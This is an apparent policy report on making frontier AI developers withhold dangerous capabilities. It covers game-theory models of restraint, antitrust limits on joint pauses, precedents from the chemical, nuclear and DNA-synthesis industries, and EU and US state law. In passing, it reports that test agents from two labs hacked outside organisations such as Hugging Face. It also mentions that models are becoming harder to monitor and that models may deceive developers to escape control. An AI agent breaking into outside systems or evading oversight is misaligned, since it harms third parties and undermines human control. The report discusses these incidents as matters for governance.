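Suppose six developers can each build a model with the same dangerous capability, and each withholds it with probability 0.9. If they decide independently, the chance that all six withhold it is 0.9^6, or about 0.53, which leaves a 0.47 chance that at least one releases it. If each withholds it with probability 0.95, the chance that all six do rises to 0.74. To raise that chance to 0.95, each would have to withhold it with probability above 0.99. Developers also face this decision again with each generation of models. At 0.9 each, the chance that all six withhold it two generations in a row is only 0.28.

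This calculation assumes that one release undoes everyone else's withholding. That is right for published weights but too pessimistic for a hosted model with working safeguards. Even if someone eventually releases the capability, the delay may have given defenders time to fix their software.

The independence assumption is also unrealistic. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on a single Saturday in September. Companies have also written their rivals' conduct into their safety frameworks, so one firm's release could give another a reason to be less cautious. If each of the six still holds back 90 percent of the time, the chance that all six do so could range from 40 percent, if no two ever release on the same occasion, to 90 percent, if they always make the same decision.

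Positive correlation therefore raises the overall chance that all developers hold back, but it can also concentrate the failures in bad times. For example, six developers might each hold back with probability 0.99 in calm conditions, which occur four times out of five, and with probability 0.54 when competition is fierce. Each developer's average would still be 0.9, and the chance that all six hold back would rise from 0.53, if they decided independently, to 0.76. In the fierce periods, though, that chance would be about 0.02. A record of restraint in calm conditions is weak evidence of what the same companies would do under pressure.

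### What a mandate changes

A legal duty changes a firm's decision if the firm expects to lose more than it gains by breaking it. The expected loss is the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. If a release is worth $100 million and the chance of detection is 50%, the penalty must be more than $200 million. If the authorities would catch only one breach in ten, it must be more than $1 billion.

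A company cannot hide a public release, so the main uncertainty is whether a regulator could prove that the model had the forbidden capability and that the developer broke the rule. Use inside the company is much easier to hide. Large fines have less effect on a firm that could not pay them, or that expects to pay only after years of litigation. An order to withdraw the model, unlike a fine, also takes away future revenue.

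In the release game, an expected penalty above $58 million makes holding back each firm's best choice, whatever its rival does. Both firms then hold back, neither pays a penalty, and each earns $100 million instead of $88 million. A company that asks for a law binding everyone may be sincere and may also be acting in its own interest, since the law removes the loss it would take if it held back while its rival released.

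The result depends on which companies the law covers. If it applies only to A, A drops to $30 million, B collects $140 million, and the damage falls by only a sixth. A heavy penalty that doesn't cover one capable competitor could do less good than a moderate one that applies to them all.

### Depending on a few executives

Even if companies had sound judgement and no rivals, there would be another objection to letting them decide. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* describes the public as "relieved" rather than "protected" after Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, because the next company's leaders might choose a broad release. The public was also relying on Anthropic's security as well as its judgement, and the article mentions reports, within weeks of the announcement, that unauthorised users had gained access to the model.

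Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes about risk. But Karpf observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. New shareholders might object to giving up revenue for safety. Fudenberg and Koh's model gives some reason to take this pressure seriously, because in it, firms that care less about later profits find restraint harder to sustain.

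Karpf also expects companies to revise voluntary proposals that get in their way, as Anthropic did when it dropped the central pledge of its safety framework. A new chief executive or board could go further and would owe the public no explanation. A hospital that Anthropic left off its list of approved users could not ask a court or an agency to review the choice, and neither could someone who thought the company had approved too many.

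Outside monitors are one possible remedy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators access like that of employees, and compared them with the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have influence because the government requires their presence and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators invited by the company may depend on it for pay, or may earn a fraction of what its staff do and hope to be hired. Amodei did call on governments to require the same of other frontier companies, which would partly address Karpf's objection.

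A government agency would also rely on a few people's judgement, and they might understand the model less well than its developer does. But courts can review an agency's decision, and voters can replace the politicians who oversee it. This makes the agency accountable, although it does not guarantee good decisions.

### Reputation, liability and customers

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks competition can also reward caution, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He concedes that commercial pressure towards lower standards is very real, and that his approach works best for the leading company, whose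 progress speeds up the whole field.

The mechanism is believable, and talented staff are scarce enough for their preferences to matter. But Amodei doesn't measure how large the effect is, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. It should also work best for practices that recruits and journalists can see, and they can't see a company quietly relax a filter.

*To regulate or not* (2019) provides a model for estimating how strong a reputation effect would have to be to deter unsafe development. In the model, firms share a market in proportion to their speed, and a firm found to be unsafe sells nothing. Suppose two firms share a market worth $100 million, where precautions cost $10 million and an unsafe firm develops 1.5 times as fast. If both are safe, each earns $40 million. An unsafe firm facing a safe one takes $60 million of sales, so skipping precautions is more profitable unless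 the chance of exposure is above one third. If exposure drives away only half of its customers, the chance must be above two thirds. Both thresholds are high, particularly for misuse, where the victims are often not the developer's customers.

Buyers will pay for some kinds of safety. A bank, for example, wants a model that does not leak its data. It has much less reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help criminals attack somebody else, because it gets most of the benefit of that refusal whichever model it buys. Every other buyer is in the same position, so customers as a group may pay for less restraint than they want.

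Liability, meaning a legal duty to compensate victims, could do more because it raises the firm's share of the damage. In the release game, a share above 5 percent would make joint restraint possible, and one above 30 percent would make each firm hold back regardless of the other. In practice, liability would be hard to prove, because a victim would have to trace an attack to a particular model and persuade a court to blame its developer for a crime that someone else committed. A very large disaster might also cost more than the company owns. And the court would rule only after the harm, when a capability that nobody can recall has already been released.

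### Agreements between rivals

If each company would hold back provided the others did, they could agree to do so together, but this is legally risky in the US. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains why a pause might count as one. A joint promise to stop developing and releasing products looks very much like an agreement to limit output. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they usually condemn agreements to limit output without hearing any justification.

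The companies could not count on a safety defence either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court called their argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead allows that judges might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause triggered by test results, because the risks are so large. But the commitments, checks and consequences for cheating that would make a pause effective would also prove that an illegal agreement existed. A company that decides on its own to pause faces little legal danger, but it cannot be confident that others will stop too.

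The antitrust risk became concrete in September 2026. Amodei's essay had called for companies to coordinate and suggested that the government issue "a narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. Six days after the essay appeared, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, and that it describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs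 want triple damages, and even a weak case would give company lawyers a reason to advise against the next joint statement.

An exemption from antitrust law would remove that fear, but it has little support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request "a ruse". Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted the enforcement agencies to say in advance what they would permit. One expert warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Such guidance might make it safer to share test results, but it could not easily cover a firm promise to withhold a product.

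Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that six firms signed an accord with President Trump in late September that provides for internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its message as "police yourselves". It may improve how companies check their models, but a signatory that expects its rivals to release a dangerous model still has the same reason to release its own first.

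Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution, though unlikely in the near term. If Congress required developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, a company that stopped would be obeying the law, and the antitrust problem would largely disappear. Even the subscribers suing over the alleged slowdown say they do not object to the companies asking Congress to regulate AI.

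## What happened when other industries relied on voluntary restraint?

In the chemical, nuclear power and synthetic DNA industries, as in AI, each firm pays for its own precautions, but one careless firm can harm everybody. All three industries wrote their own rules, with results that ranged from poor to apparently very good. By contrast, governments agreed in 2013 to control exports of hacking software. The aftermath of that agreement is the closest precedent for a law about AI's cyber skills.

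### Responsible Care

The US chemical industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care in October 1989. Five years earlier, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole industry. The association required every member to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required each company to run a programme for reducing pollution but set no targets for the reduction. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did so in the programme's first decade, and one of its board members described the approach as gentle persuasion with no force behind it.

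King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cleaned up faster than other firms. Membership rose from 130 firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996. They used a federal database of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below what they estimated was normal for its size and line of business that year. A firm counted as improving if the average score of its facilities fell.

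Members polluted more than comparable firms when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. The rest of the industry began improving faster after 1990, while members continued at roughly their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that some weak performers joined to hide their poor records, because membership made good and bad firms look alike to outsiders. They were cautious about the slower improvement, which was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for fixed differences between firms. But that test relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The safer conclusion is that they found no evidence that the programme made its members improve faster.

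Because firms chose whether to join, it is hard to compare members with non-members. The programme would look worse than it was if companies struggling with pollution joined to get help, and better if companies that already planned to clean up joined for the credit. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to remove this bias by predicting membership from circumstances that should not directly affect a given plant, such as the characteristics of the firm's other plants. In an earlier draft, they gave the example of Dow Chemical. Pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, but would not in itself reduce pollution at its plant in Louisiana. The method fails if Dow carries cleaner techniques from one plant to the other.

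Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found a worse result for the programme than King and Lenox did. Across 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with equivalent non-member plants. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4 percent a year, so the increase offset more than three years of typical reductions.

The record on accidents looks better. Over the same period, membership prevented an estimated 0.66 to 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, depending on the statistical method. The difference from pollution makes sense, because firms have more reason to take good advice when they would bear the loss themselves. An explosion injures a company's own staff and stops its production, while emissions mostly harm the neighbours.

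Critics of the early programme often blamed its lack of outside checks. The association made independent certification compulsory from 2005, which let researchers test whether such checks improved results. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found none on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Both studies could have missed a small benefit. Still, a certifier can check only what a code requires, and a plant can run a pollution programme without polluting less. Audits of AI companies' safety frameworks would have the same problem, because most of those frameworks do not define acceptable risk in measurable terms.

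### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. Membership is voluntary, but every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) describes how INPO continuously monitors operating data and sends teams to each site. The chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, told Camacho that this was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

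James Ellis, a former head of INPO, credits its success partly to how it reports its findings. Inspection teams include staff from other plants, who know where to look. The teams grade each plant numerically and brief its chief executive. Keeping the grades confidential probably makes plant staff more candid, but it prevents the public from checking the results. A poor grade brings pressure from other utilities and can raise a plant's insurance costs.

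Utilities accept this scrutiny because an accident at one plant could ruin them all. Public reaction to the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan halted an expected revival of nuclear power in the US and, as Camacho notes, spurred Germany to close its reactors. In the US, the Price-Anderson Act links plants more directly. If an accident costs more than the damaged plant's insurance covers, the operators of all the other reactors have to contribute. Jack Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, calls this "a suicide pact" and believes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Camacho reports, more cautiously, that insurers use INPO's practices as a key reference when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

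INPO is also backed by the NRC, which licenses reactors and can shut them down, so a utility that ignored its peers would soon have to deal with the government. King and Lenox quote Joseph Rees, who wrote a detailed study of INPO, calling the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They report that INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown.

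It is hard to say how much of the industry's safety record is due to INPO. Every plant joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and federal regulation also became stricter after Three Mile Island. Camacho cites 1998 modelling from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. This suggests that much of INPO's advice also makes money for the plants that follow it. An INPO executive put the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million.

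New companies may not share this view. Of nine firms in a government pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Most of the new developers have never built a reactor and so have never seen the savings. The NRC also plans fewer inspections at power plants, and its chair has defended this by citing the industry's strong safety culture. That seems risky if fear of the regulator helps keep that culture strong. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a White House commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling. The commission's co-chairman wanted it in addition to strong federal regulation, Claims Journal (2010) reported.

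### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories buy DNA made to order, and someone with a virus's published genetic sequence may be able to build the virus from purchased pieces, as researchers did with poliovirus in 2002. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how some suppliers then began checking orders against the sequences of dangerous organisms, although no law required it. Many other suppliers did not check. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter invented a company and had a short, harmless fragment of the smallpox genome delivered to a house in London.

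DNA suppliers disagreed about how thorough the checks should be. Software could find possible matches, but experts had to examine them, and falling DNA prices left less money to pay for this. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers proposed a faster, cheaper check that involved no human review and compared orders with a preselected list of worrying sequences, which they would keep updating. Critics said it would be less effective than what many firms already did, and by September its backers had dropped it. In November both manufacturers joined three others in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members agreed to compare every order with several databases, have an expert review any match, check who the customer was and keep records for eight years. This was a real success for voluntary restraint, because rivals settled on the more expensive standard without being forced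 to.

The consortium had no power over suppliers that stayed outside it. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. Others may screen without advertising it, so the number that screen is probably higher. A supplier that skips screening can charge less, deliver faster and attract the customers that others would question.

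Consortium members' checks also had gaps. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered fragments that together were enough to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped them, including 12 of the 13 consortium members tested. Checking each order separately does not catch a dangerous sequence that has been split into pieces. A law that only required every supplier to follow the consortium's practice would not have closed this gap.

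Governments are now moving towards compulsion at different speeds:

| | Who has a duty | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Recipients of federal life-science funding, who must buy from certified suppliers | Loss of funding, and up to five years' exclusion from it | Issued November 2026; in full force from October 2027 |
| EU | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | Up to 5 percent of annual global revenue | Proposed December 2025; adoption expected in 2027 |
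| UK | Nobody; suppliers and buyers have official guidance | None | Published October 2024 |

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) compares the European and British approaches. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2026) describes the new American policy. Under that policy, certified suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, using a system that a federal standards agency has verified. The agency will also test suppliers by trying to get past their checks, rather than relying on their assurances.

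The American policy applies only to people who take federal funding. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* (2026) estimates that about 25 percent of US research on human pathogens is done without federal funding. A bipartisan Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would extend screening to the private sector. Mehta and Hopkins think a US mandate could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders, since foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell to American buyers.

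Some of the strongest support for a screening mandate comes from DNA manufacturers that already screen orders, because they lose business to those that do not. In June 2026, leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter asking for compulsory screening. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also signed it.

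A DNA supplier resembles a developer that hosts its own model, since each can inspect a request before filling it. The closest equivalent to open weights is the benchtop synthesizer, a machine that prints DNA in the buyer's laboratory. The new US policy requires these machines to block any job that a verified screening system has not authorised. That safeguard would not work for a published model, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove it.

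### Export controls on hacking tools

The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates the export controls of about 40 countries on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. It is not legally binding, but its members write the agreed list into their national laws. In December 2013, after European companies sold spyware to repressive governments, the members added controls connected with "intrusion software".

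The controls defined intrusion software as software that is designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools or defeat a device's protective measures, and that also takes or alters data or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside. They exempted intrusion software itself but covered products for creating, delivering or operating it, and "technology" (technical information) for developing it. The drafters had spyware sellers in mind, but their definition was based on what the software did, regardless of who used it or why. Many of the exploits that security researchers write to prove that a flaw is real therefore also fit the definition.

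The US Commerce Department proposed its version in May 2015. Companies would have needed a licence to export the controlled items to any country except Canada, and the department would normally have refused one for products that could use zero-days. Researchers feared they would need a licence to explain an exploit to a foreign software maker, or even to a colleague from abroad. Google said it might need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands. Published information was exempt, so publishing an exploit might have been legally easier than sending it privately to the company that could fix the flaw. Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Japan that year because of the legal complications.

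The department never put that version into force. In 2016 the US went back to the other members to renegotiate, and in December 2017 the members exempted technical information exchanged to report a vulnerability or respond to an attack. They also narrowed the control on software that operates intrusion tools so that it covered only software for commanding and controlling them. The US rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. Under it, companies can send most of the controlled items to most countries without a licence, but tighter limits apply to certain governments and destinations.

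A duty on AI developers to withhold dangerous capabilities would bind a few large companies with legal departments, whereas the Wassenaar controls threatened thousands of individual researchers. But the drafting problem is the same. A rule against models that can "develop exploits" would also cover models that are useful to defenders, and lawmakers would have to decide in advance which exchanges between defenders to protect. Wassenaar's members protected such exchanges only after four years of complaints.

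### How frontier AI compares

In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King describes three features that effective programmes share: pressure groups or the threat of regulation discipline their members, somebody impartial judges compliance, and members have a forum for revising the rules. The nuclear and chemical cases suggest that it also matters who suffers when precautions fail. DNA screening has the further problem that some firms never join.

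AI companies meet the easiest of these conditions. They are few, they already talk to one another about safety, and they revise their frameworks often. They let some outsiders test their models, but mostly by invitation and on terms the companies agree to. INPO's inspectors can see everything partly because utilities have less to fear from each other. King and Lenox note that government regulation reduced competition among utilities. An AI company that opened its unreleased models to a rival's engineers would give away its most valuable secrets, and its lawyers would also worry about antitrust law.

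Frontier AI differs most from nuclear power in how companies can be punished. No US agency licenses AI developers or routinely inspects them, and no insurer can shut a company down by refusing to cover it. An AI company that leaves a voluntary scheme or quietly does less than it promised mainly risks bad publicity. Responsible Care's members faced the same risk, and it did not make them pollute less.

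AI companies share in the harm from some dangers more than others. A developer whose own agents escape control during a test suffers embarrassment and delay, much as a utility does after an accident, so voluntary precautions against this have a fair chance of holding. Misuse by customers mainly harms strangers, as pollution does, and the chemical industry's programme did worst on pollution.

Covering every developer may be the hardest condition to meet. INPO could include every nuclear plant in the country, and nobody can build another one unnoticed. The best open-weight AI models come from Chinese developers that are some months behind the leading American companies. An American scheme would not bind those developers, and anyone its members turned away could use the Chinese models instead.

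## Do laws already in force require developers to withhold anything?

The European Union can order a developer to withdraw a frontier model, and its rules commit many leading developers to hold back models whose risks they judge unacceptable. The American state laws on frontier AI require developers to publish a safety policy, follow it and report serious incidents, but they let the company decide whether to release a model and give states no power to order its withdrawal.

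California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois legislators passed a bill, SB 315, which was awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. By November, *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), listed Illinois with New York as states that had adopted frameworks like California's.

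| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | Those whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 training operations | Those with models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Much as in California | Much as in California |
| What they must publish | A summary of training content; most safety documents go to the regulator | A safety framework and a report on each new model | Much as in California | Much as in California; they must also hire independent auditors |
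| Ban on release | No general ban, but the Commission can demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None | None | None |
| Enforcer | European Commission, through its AI Office | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations | $3 million for later violations |

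European penalties can be much larger than Californian ones. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion could owe $600 million in Europe. In the release game described earlier, holding back alone cost a firm $58 million, so a one-in-ten chance of that fine would be enough to deter a release. A single Californian penalty would be too small to deter it, even if the firm were certain to pay.

### Europe's rule against unacceptable risk

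Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to test it, including by attacking it, and to assess and reduce the risks it poses across the EU. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The article does not mention withholding, but releasing a model without adequately reducing its risks would arguably break the duty to reduce them. The Act may therefore imply a ban on release in extreme cases.

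The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more explicit. Its Safety and Security chapter tells developers how they can meet Article 55. A signatory must set out in advance how it will decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable, and may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. If they are not, or soon will not be, it must first reduce them to an acceptable level. It can do this by keeping the model off the market, restricting it, withdrawing or recalling it, or adding safeguards. It must then assess the risks again before going ahead.

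This chapter comes closer to a duty to withhold than any other rule now in force in Europe or the American states. It covers a model's development and internal use as well as its release, and every signatory must assess the risk that its model could help carry out cyberattacks. But each signatory decides how much risk is acceptable. The chapter calls for measurable risk levels with a margin for error, and signatories must justify them to the AI Office, which is more than California requires. Even so, a signatory could set a lenient limit and find a way to justify it.

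Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Developers that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply with Article 55. The Commission cannot fine a signatory just for departing from the Code, but the signatory would lose its easiest way to prove that it complies with the Act.

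### What the Commission can order

The Commission can put pressure on a developer in steps. It can first demand documents and information by a set deadline, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 91*, a page of the official guide to the law. It can then evaluate the model, either itself or through independent experts, and demand access to the model and its source code, according to the Service Desk's *Article 92*.

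The most relevant power is in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, which lets the Commission ask a developer to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission may also ask a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The Act calls these requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. Before making a request, the Commission may negotiate with the developer and turn any safety commitments the developer offers into binding ones.

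The text requires only that withdrawal be "necessary and appropriate", without a finding of serious concern, although the EU's courts might expect similar evidence before upholding a fine for refusing. This makes the power a release veto rather than a licence. Signatories of the Code must normally send the AI Office a risk report before releasing a model, so the Office should at least have some warning.

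Developers have had to meet these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) says the new powers include evaluation before release. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of the most capable models.

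OpenAI and Anthropic have since become the first serious test, after agents from both companies hacked outside organisations during tests that summer. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

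In early December the Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was still assessing their replies. It had therefore not used its power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model against either company. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January.

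Those investigations may depend on an exemption. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think the incidents are therefore exempt. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that exception seems to be meant for deliberate trials, and neither company meant its agents to attack real targets. If the lawyers are right, the Commission can have a model taken off the market but has little power over one that a developer keeps and tests internally.

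The duty to report incidents has a similar weakness. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal report with the AI Office about a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to, because the Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in may cause none of these. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests that this uncertainty may partly explain why OpenAI filed no report, and argues for reading the duty more broadly.

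The Commission also has few people for the work. The unit that evaluates models has 36 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In November several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to use every available power, up to fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to check developers' claims itself, since the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about their own models. Without such checks, the authority could learn of a danger only from the developer, and a veto would be of little use.

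### What the American states require

The three state laws share most of their text. They require a large developer to explain in a framework how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its model weights and decides whether to use or release a model. The developer must review the framework every year and, when it releases a new model, publish a report covering the model's intended uses, restrictions and risk assessment results. The laws therefore require a procedure for deciding on release but do not specify what the decision must be.

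CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine sets of rules and proposals, concludes that the EU covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any of the states. American laws focus on weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes committed with little human control and, in most cases, loss of control over AI. They also set a high threshold for harm, generally more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

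Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. California shortens the limit to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the states' definitions of these incidents generally require actual harm, although they also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. If an AI agent broke into another company's servers but injured nobody, the break-in might not meet the definition, even though a regulator could learn a great deal from it about what the model can do.

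Illinois goes furthest in checking compliance, because it requires large developers to hire independent auditors. Legislators in California and New York considered similar requirements and dropped them. California legislators added an outside evaluation requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote, so a developer now has to disclose only whether it used outside evaluators. An audit could expose a company that ignored its own framework, but it could not by itself stop a release that the framework allowed.

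### How the release bans disappeared

Legislators in California and New York passed bans on dangerous releases. California's SB 1047 of 2024 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. It would have barred a developer from making such a model available if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from, for example, an attack on critical infrastructure. The ban would also have applied to the developer's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance.

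Opponents objected to several parts of the bill. In July 2024, Anthropic asked legislators to punish companies for catastrophes they caused rather than enforce detailed rules before any harm had happened, because nobody yet knew which precautions worked best. Legislators partly agreed and limited financial penalties to cases where harm had occurred or was imminent. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that developers would stop publishing open models if they could be held responsible for what others did with them. The bill also required a way to shut a model down completely, often called a kill switch. CSIS describes this as one of the most controversial provisions, and none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes it.

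Governor Newsom gave different reasons in his veto message. He thought a law covering only the largest and most expensive models would give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on better evidence about how AI was developing. These are fair criticisms of the bill's scope, but they do not explain the contents of SB 53, which he signed a year later. It kept the same computing threshold and reserved most of its duties for large companies, but dropped the ban, which his message had not singled out.

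Newsom had meanwhile commissioned advice from a group of experts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach and favoured transparency and independent testing of models. It did not endorse any particular bill. The legislature adopted most of the transparency recommendations but made the testing optional.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban much like California's. It would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with language close to SB 53. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation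 and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

Hochul presented the result as a common standard for the country's leading technology states. That is a better argument for identical forms and deadlines than against a ban, because a developer that withheld a model to comply with New York law would not have broken any rule in California. Federal pressure probably mattered too. President Trump had issued an executive order that month creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and a ban on releases would have been an obvious target.

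The most serious objection to both bans was that a developer could not know in advance what a court would call an "unreasonable" risk. Courts routinely apply similar standards in negligence cases, but usually after an accident has shown what went wrong. Here a company would have had to estimate the chance of a disaster that had never happened, using tests that experts still dispute. A cautious company might have withheld useful models, and a reckless one could have found an expert to call the risk reasonable. This is a reason to write a clearer ban rather than to have no ban. But a clearer ban would have required legislators to say which capabilities were too dangerous, and neither bill did.

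According to CSIS, the most demanding state bills generally failed, while those resembling existing industry practice became law. That resemblance made the laws easier to pass and cheaper to obey, but it also means they mostly require companies to do what the more careful ones already did.

### California's case against OpenAI

In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 over GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) wrote that the accusation might become the first test of the law. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

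California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on older and more general laws when he sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face in July. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code that lets public authorities act against a public nuisance. A public nuisance is something that interferes with the rights of a whole community, such as a factory that poisons the air.

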